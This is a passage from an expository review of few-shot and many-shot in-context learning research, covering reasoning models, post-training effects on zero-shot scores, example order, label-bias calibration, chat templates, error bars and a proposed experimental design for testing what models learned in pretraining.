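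| Number theory | Qwen3-14B | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| Detective novels | Qwen3-14B | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |

Qwen3-14B's geometry score was flat up to 64 examples and then jumped 8 points. Its score on the detective novels fell. GPT-5.2, the stronger model, did not improve on geometry.

Chung and colleagues report no zero-shot scores, which is the main gap in the evidence. Qwen3-14B did better on geometry with 128 solutions than with 16, but it might have done better still with none. Mathstral scored more than 11 points lower with 16 dataset solutions than with no examples, and a model that lost that much could gain 7 points and still score below its zero-shot result.

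Qwen3-14B also wrote about 24% less reasoning as its geometry score rose. Chung and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned the procedures from the examples and had less to work out. But reasoning can get shorter for other reasons. *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote 76.8% less reasoning when 15 questions shared a prompt, with little change in accuracy.

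A control experiment tested more directly whether the models used the solutions. The researchers kept every question and final answer but replaced all the solutions with a copy of the first one, so that the steps no longer matched the problems. These are the geometry scores:

| Model | Solutions | 16 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Matching | 57.6 | 67.0 |
| | Same one repeated | 57.6 | 65.8 |
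| Qwen3-14B | Matching | 66.2 | 73.1 |
| | Same one repeated | 67.0 | 70.6 |

The repeated solution preserved most of the smaller model's rise and about half of the larger one's. Chung and colleagues emphasise the drops at 128 examples, but these are only 1.3 and 2.5 points. Most of Qwen3-8B's gain from the extra examples did not come from seeing how to solve each problem. As with Min and colleagues' random labels, the content of the examples mattered less than it seemed to.

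#### The order of the solutions

Chung's team shuffled each set of examples five times and measured the spread of the scores. The spread grew with the number of examples, whereas in Bertsch and colleagues' classification tests order mattered less in longer prompts. The pattern was weaker when Chung's team repeated the test with new examples. For Qwen2.5-14B on geometry, the standard deviation grew from 0.8 points with 16 examples to 1.6 with 90, but for Qwen3-14B on number theory it was 0.9 with 16 and 0.8 with 128.

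They also looked for a good order. A separate model turned each worked solution into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, so an ordered list of examples traces a path. At each example the path turns by an angle

θᵢ = angle between (eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁) and (eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the point for the i-th example. Orders with less turning tended to score higher (a correlation of −0.55 between total turning and accuracy). Choosing a smooth path raised GPT-5.2's geometry score from 75.4% to 80.8% with 64 examples. With the smooth order, though, GPT-5.2 scored 81.2% with 16 examples and 76.0% with 128, so better ordering did not make a longer prompt worthwhile.

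### How far the studies conflict

| Study | Models | Who wrote the solutions | Examples | Compared with no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Instruction-tuned | People, or stronger models | Up to 8 | Mostly level or lower; higher for weak models |
| Pushkin and colleagues | Instruction-tuned | People | 1 to 16 | Lower, except for Llama |
| Pushkin and colleagues | Instruction-tuned | The model itself | 1 to 16 | Close to level; higher for Llama |
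| Wang and colleagues | Reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | 1 to 3 | Lower |
| Ge and colleagues | Reasoning | Mostly short dataset solutions | 1 to 5 | Much higher, from a doubtful baseline |
| Chung and colleagues | Both kinds | Datasets, or the model itself | 16 to 128 | Not reported |

The studies agree most about who should write the solutions. Like Pushkin's team, Chung and colleagues found that models did best with solutions they had written themselves, even some with wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B got 23.6% of geometry problems right with 16 correct solutions from the dataset, and 35.6% with 16 of its own that ended in wrong answers. Solutions by a stronger model could also lower accuracy in long prompts. When the number of examples rose from 16 to 128, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on number theory fell from 86.3% to 81.2% with solutions by Qwen3-14B, but rose from 83.6% to 88.5% with its own.

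Similar problems also made poor examples in both studies that tested them. Chung's team found that models did worse on mathematics with the examples most similar to each question than with the least similar ones. Wang and colleagues used only close matches, so their choice of examples may explain some of the losses they found.

Wang's falling curves still conflict with Chung's rising ones. They cover different ranges, so a score could drop with the first few examples and recover over the next hundred. None of these studies tracked a reasoning model on one test from zero to 128 examples. *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) covers part of the gap with algebra tasks. Gemini 2.0, with and without a reasoning mode, generally improved with examples, levelled off at about ten and mostly got worse beyond 50.

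Examples can also help reasoning models a lot on tasks other than mathematics. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 improved from 76.8% with no examples to 91.3% with 30 when sorting Amazon reviews into five levels. As with the categories of bank queries, a model can't deduce where people drew the line between four stars and five, however long it reasons.

### What post-training does to a zero-shot score

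In 2022, text-davinci-002 answered 10.4% of GSM8K problems with no examples and no instruction to reason. Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model, now answers 88.6%. Pretraining has improved, but developers also train models on worked solutions afterwards, so zero-shot scores don't measure pretraining alone. Cheng and Pushkin drew examples from GSM8K's training questions, which Alibaba had already used to train Qwen2.5, so those examples would have given the model almost no new information.

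DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, is the clearest case of post-training changing a zero-shot score. The company gave a base model problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for correct results and for keeping its reasoning and answer in separate sections. It used no human-written solutions. Over 10,400 training steps and more than five million attempts, the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Both scores followed the same pretraining, so pretraining can't explain the 62-point gain.

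DeepSeek's researchers say that pretraining still made that rise possible. According to them, the base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code and could already produce plausible solutions, and post-training rewarded the good ones. On this view, post-training did permanently what "Let's think step by step" did for one prompt. But five million attempts could also have taught the model new skills, and we can't tell which happened from a zero-shot score.

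The boundary between pretraining and post-training is also less clear than it was in 2020. DeepSeek found that some web pages in its pretraining text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A recent base model may therefore have learned the habits of a chat model without any post-training.

Post-training can lower a zero-shot score too, as chat tuning did for factual recall. To separate its effects from those of pretraining, researchers need to test both the base model and the finished one, with examples in the prompts because base models follow instructions poorly. Cheng's team found that base models often repeated themselves or ignored the instructions, so the team left them out. Outsiders can't make the comparison for a model like GPT-5.2, which OpenAI offers only in its finished form.

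## How comparisons of shot counts go wrong

A score "with five examples" often depends on many more than five, because the researcher has usually tried several wordings, orders and numbers of examples on other labelled items before the test and kept the combination that worked best. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) call this tuned few-shot learning in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*. They measured how much worse models do in true few-shot learning, where the researcher has only the five examples to choose with.

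### Choosing a prompt with five examples

They tested nine models, with 82 million to 175 billion weights, on 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born. For each kind, they chose among up to 16 differently worded prompts using only five solved examples. Their main method put four of the examples in the prompt, recorded the probability the model gave to the answer to the fifth, and repeated this with each example left out in turn. They averaged the results over all 120 orders of the five examples so that the choice wouldn't depend on a lucky order.

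The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones, recovering only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. With the largest GPT-3 model, the method found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for picking at random. With most of the smaller models, the chosen prompt beat an average one only about 56% of the time. Choosing with 40 examples instead of five made no clear difference.

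The same problem affects fine-tuning. ADAPET, a method that trains a model on 32 examples, had a published average of 77.3 on SuperGLUE, compared with 74.1 for an earlier method called PET. When Perez and colleagues chose two of ADAPET's settings using only the 32 examples, its average was 73.0, which erased its lead over PET.

Zero-shot scores can also depend on hidden examples. OpenAI's CLIP is a model that matches images with text. Perez and colleagues found from its published code that its developers had tuned its prompts and label names on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. The developers reported a gain of 5% from tuning the prompts alone.

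If a carefully tuned prompt does well on items that weren't used to tune it, the ability was probably in the weights, so tuning is a reasonable way to find out what a model learned in pretraining. But it is a poor way to measure how much five examples contribute, because the items used for tuning contributed too. It is also unfair to compare a tuned few-shot prompt with the first zero-shot prompt someone wrote.

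### The same examples in a different order

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested all 24 possible orders of four example film reviews, two positive and two negative. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

An order of examples that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next largest. Between GPT-3 models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion weights, the rankings of the 24 orders had a correlation of only 0.05. Adding examples raised the average score but left a wide spread between orders. The largest models' scores varied less with order on film reviews, but not on every task.

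If a researcher uses one random order for four examples and another for eight, the difference in scores may come from the order rather than the number of examples. Bertsch and colleagues shuffled 1,000 examples and found that order matters less in some tasks when modern models are given long prompts, but *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* found that the effect of order grew with the number of worked solutions. *Order Matters* (2025) reports that orders that work well everywhere are hard to find.

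### Repeated labels

With most of the bad orders, the models gave far too many reviews the same label. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) traced this to three biases in GPT-3. It favours labels that are frequent in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that are common in its pretraining text. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, the 2.7-billion-parameter model answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time. When sorting encyclopedia entries by topic, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the two topics were equally common in the test.

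Zhao and colleagues corrected for these biases by putting "N/A" where the review would go. The model should have no preference, so any preference it shows is bias. They then divided it out:

adjusted score of a label = P(label, given the review) / P(label, given "N/A")

In one prompt, the model gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive. Suppose it then gives a real review a 60% chance. Dividing by the "N/A" probabilities gives adjusted scores of 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the answer changes from positive to negative.

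The correction can change the direction of a shot curve. These are the average accuracies of the 2.7-billion model:

| Test | Scoring | 0 examples | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Usual | 57.2 | 67.3 | 59.1 | 54.0 |
| | Corrected | 71.4 | 79.1 | 79.9 | 82.0 |
| Encyclopedia topics | Usual | 36.0 | 25.9 | 61.0 | 72.6 |
| | Corrected | 38.7 | 61.6 | 66.0 | 74.8 |

We might conclude from the first row that more than one example harms the model, and from the second that it keeps learning, even though the model and the examples are the same in both rows.

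The drop from 36.0% to 25.9% on topics occurs because the model, given a single example, often repeats that example's label, and there are 14 possible labels. Researchers should rule out this more ordinary explanation before turning to Lin and Lee's idea that one example can bring out the wrong skill. The usual zero-shot scores also understate what the model learned in pretraining. In one film-review prompt, requiring a probability of 68% instead of 50% before answering "positive" would have made the model 94% accurate.

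### No single best number

Many studies compare models or methods at one fixed number of examples. *Dynamic Demonstrations Controller for In-Context Learning* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether one number suits every case. On MPQA, a set of positive and negative opinions, a 6.7-billion-weight Cerebras-GPT model scored 71.5% at "8-shot", 83.1% at "16-shot" and 79.8% at "32-shot". The paper counted shots per label, and MPQA has two labels, so these prompts had 16, 32 and 64 examples. On a dataset with five labels, "8-shot" would mean 40 examples.

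The largest GPT-3 model did best with two examples per label on customer reviews, eight on RTE and 32 on MPQA. On film reviews rated on a five-point scale, going from one to eight examples per label lowered the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter model and raised GPT-3's. The gap between two models therefore depends on how many examples the researcher chose.

The range of shot counts tested also matters. *Seeing the Unseen* reports a sharp jump between 16 and 32 examples in sorting text into two classes. An experiment that stopped at 16 would not have shown it.

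### What changes along with the count

More examples also make a longer prompt. Xie and colleagues tested GPT-3 on LAMBADA, which requires supplying a passage's last word, first with five short examples and then with five longer ones. The longer examples closed about 56% of the gap between five short examples and ten. The gain from longer examples was less than one point of accuracy, so it isn't strong evidence, but it suggests that part of the apparent effect of more examples comes from more text.

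*On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) controls for prompt length by comparing two ways of extending a prompt to 64,000 tokens: adding new examples and repeating the first few. On tasks that require a model to use the whole set of examples, the improvement came from the new ones. This control is worth running every time because Gemini improved when given second copies of relevant examples in experiments by Golchin, Chen and colleagues.

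The mix of labels also changes with the number of examples, even when a short prompt can cover every label. With two equally common labels, four random examples split evenly only 37.5% of the time, and a single example can't be balanced. GPT-3's bias towards labels that appear often in the prompt therefore distorts a curve most at its left end, where prompts have few examples.

Long prompts can also lose text without anyone noticing. In *What Makes Good In-context Demonstrations for Code Intelligence Tasks with LLMs?*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's Codex up to 64 examples of fixing bugs in programs. Codex accepted 8,001 tokens, so the researchers gave each example an equal share, about 242 tokens with 32 examples and 123 with 64. Accuracy peaked at 32 examples and then fell sharply. With 64, the limit cut over 80% of the examples short, and those lost 44% of their characters.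 On a task whose examples were short enough to fit, accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Someone who saw only the bug-fixing results might have blamed interference from too many examples.

Gao and colleagues also drew a doubtful conclusion about training data. In one test, Codex matched only 0.2% of the reference programs without examples and 21.4% with four well-chosen ones. Gao and colleagues took the low zero-shot scores as a sign that the models had probably not memorised the tests. But a match required exactly the same code, so a model that didn't know the expected form would fail whether or not it had seen the test in training.

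Format problems affect other scores in the same way. Chat models in *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2024) often opened zero-shot answers with phrases like "Sure! I can help you with that", which made them hard to score automatically. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), a 256-token limit cut off 65% of the answers on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the scoring program couldn't read 5% to 12% of the answers. Examples can raise such a score just by changing the form of the answer, as they did for Qwen2.5 on GSM8K.

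### Chat templates

Chat models expect a template, a set of markers that show where each message begins and ends. Researchers have to decide whether to use it and where to put the examples. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) show how much these choices can matter. They tested 15 instruction-tuned models on 2,365 school science questions, with no examples and with two, using 16 combinations of wording and answer order.

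Without examples, Llama-3.2-3B beat the smaller Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points. With two examples, it trailed by 16.6 points because its accuracy fell from 88.5% to 67.7%. Li and Ni had put both examples in the same message as the question. When they presented the examples as earlier turns of the conversation instead, Llama's accuracy on a comparable set of prompts rose from 67% to 89%, about its zero-shot level. The same change in format barely affected Falcon3-3B's accuracy.

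Averaging a model's scores with zero and two examples can hide changes in ranking. Across four benchmarks, Li and Ni found 16 pairs of models whose ranking reversed between the two settings, and averaging still gave a clear winner in 15 of them. Fifteen of the 16 reversals involved Llama-3.2-3B, so they may largely reflect that model's trouble with one layout. Li and Ni recommend reporting results separately for each number of examples, with the same set of wordings and answer orders for every model.

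A template doesn't always help. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that using one lowered accuracy on all six models tested, on 200 mathematics questions with one example in each prompt. In *CLEVA* (2023), GPT-4 and ChatGPT did about equally well whether the examples came as plain text or as a conversation. If a researcher uses a template for the zero-shot prompt and plain text for the others, the change in score from zero-shot to the next shot count includes the effect of dropping the template, which could raise or lower the score.

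### Chance, and the best of seven

Even a well-designed prompt gives a score that depends on which questions happen to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, a measure of how far the score is likely to be off:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error of an accuracy score is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. With 150 questions and 80% accuracy, it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 150) = 0.033, or 3.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side, from roughly 74% to 86%. For one year's AIME, with 30 problems and 50% accuracy, the standard error is 9 points.

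Shot curves add a further problem because they make it easy to pick the highest point. Suppose a model is truly 80% accurate at each of seven counts, from 0 to 32 examples. The seven measured scores will still differ by chance, and if they are independent, the highest will be on average 1.35 standard errors, or 4.4 points, above the true accuracy. A paper that reported the highest score would therefore give about 84.4%. Comparing the best of the six counts above zero with the zero-shot score would show an average gain of 4.1 points where none exists.

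The inflation is smaller when every count uses the same questions, because an easy set of questions raises all the scores together. If the errors at any two counts have correlation r, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r). A realistic value of r is about 0.42, based on Cheng and colleagues' results on GSM8K, where about half of the problems that Llama 3.1 8B got wrong without examples were also wrong with eight.

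| Equally good conditions tried | Inflation of the best score, independent questions | Same questions, correlation 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 points | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| 16 | 5.8 | 4.4 |

Perez and colleagues' "best" prompts probably benefited from this too. They scored each prompt on about 120 facts and seem to have used the same facts to pick the best one, so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller than 5 to 7 points.

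Testing two shot counts on the same questions also makes the comparison between them more precise. Miller recommends taking the difference in scores question by question. If the two scores have standard errors a and b, the standard error of their difference is √(a² + b² − 2rab), where r is the correlation between the two counts' scores on the same questions. When a and b are both about 3.3 points, the standard error of the difference is 4.6 points if the questions differ and 3.5 if they are the same and r is 0.42. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the error further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that on HumanEval's 164 problems, this cuts the error of a paired comparison from about 4 points to 1 or 2.

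More questions can't remove the luck involved in drawing the examples. If s is the spread of scores between different sets of examples and m is the number of sets tried, then roughly

standard error ≈ √( p(1 − p)/n + s²/m )

With four film reviews in the prompt, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues found that the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of 10.2 points across sets of examples. At 80% accuracy, testing one set on 150 questions would give a standard error of 10.7 points. Using 1,500 questions would lower it only to 10.3, while testing ten sets on the original 150 questions would lower it to 4.6.

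Published error bars often leave out such effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's estimate that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Miller gives an example from DROP, which has several questions about each passage. Treating those questions as unrelated gave a standard error of 0.44, when the correct figure was 1.34.

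### A design that supports a claim about pretraining

Suppose a researcher wants to show that a model learned in pretraining to tell praise from complaint, and that examples only help it apply that skill. The zero-shot prompt should state the task, list the allowed labels and specify the answer format. Every other prompt should use the same instruction and template, with only the examples added.

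The sets of examples should be nested, so that the eight-example prompt contains the four examples from the shorter prompt and four new ones. Otherwise each step along the curve replaces earlier examples as well as adding new ones. Sets of two or more examples should have equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. Half the one-example prompts should use a positive review and half a negative one. The researcher should draw about ten such series, shuffle the order within them, and test every prompt on the same reviews. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* does much of this, and notes that some of the spread in its results comes from sampling a single answer per prompt.

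The experiment also needs a base model, because post-training changes a chat model's zero-shot score. The base model may handle the instruction badly, so the researcher should compare the probabilities it gives the two labels as well as read its output.

Two controls separate what the model knew from what the prompt supplied. The first measures the curve again with random labels and with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1". The second uses reviews written after the model's training cutoff. The model will still know the task, so a stricter version uses a new rule, such as labelling reviews by an invented property that only the examples reveal.

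For each shot count, the researcher should report overall accuracy and, as a separate score for format, the share of answers that are valid labels. Accuracy computed only on valid answers can be misleading, because a model may give a clear label only when the review is easy to classify. The researcher can avoid dropping the hard cases by asking for the final label in a second prompt.

If the paper needs one best count, the researcher should choose it on separate reviews and then run the test once. Chandra, Ganguly and Ounis (2024), in *One size doesn't fit all*, choose the count for their standard few-shot baseline on a tenth of the training set. They also report what a method could achieve by using the test answers to pick counts, but label that figure an upper limit. Perez and colleagues would include the reviews used to choose the count in the number of examples, and would list every prompt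 the researcher tried.

With six counts above zero, ten series and 500 test reviews, this takes 30,000 answers for each kind of label, or 90,000 for ordinary, random and arbitrary labels together. Testing the finished model as well as the base model doubles that. The claim about pretraining would be well supported if the base model classified new reviews accurately without examples, after correction for its preferred label, and if correct labels then helped little more than random ones. If accuracy started near 50% and rose only when the labels carried information, the examples would be supplying something the model lacked, or at least something the instruction had failed to bring out.
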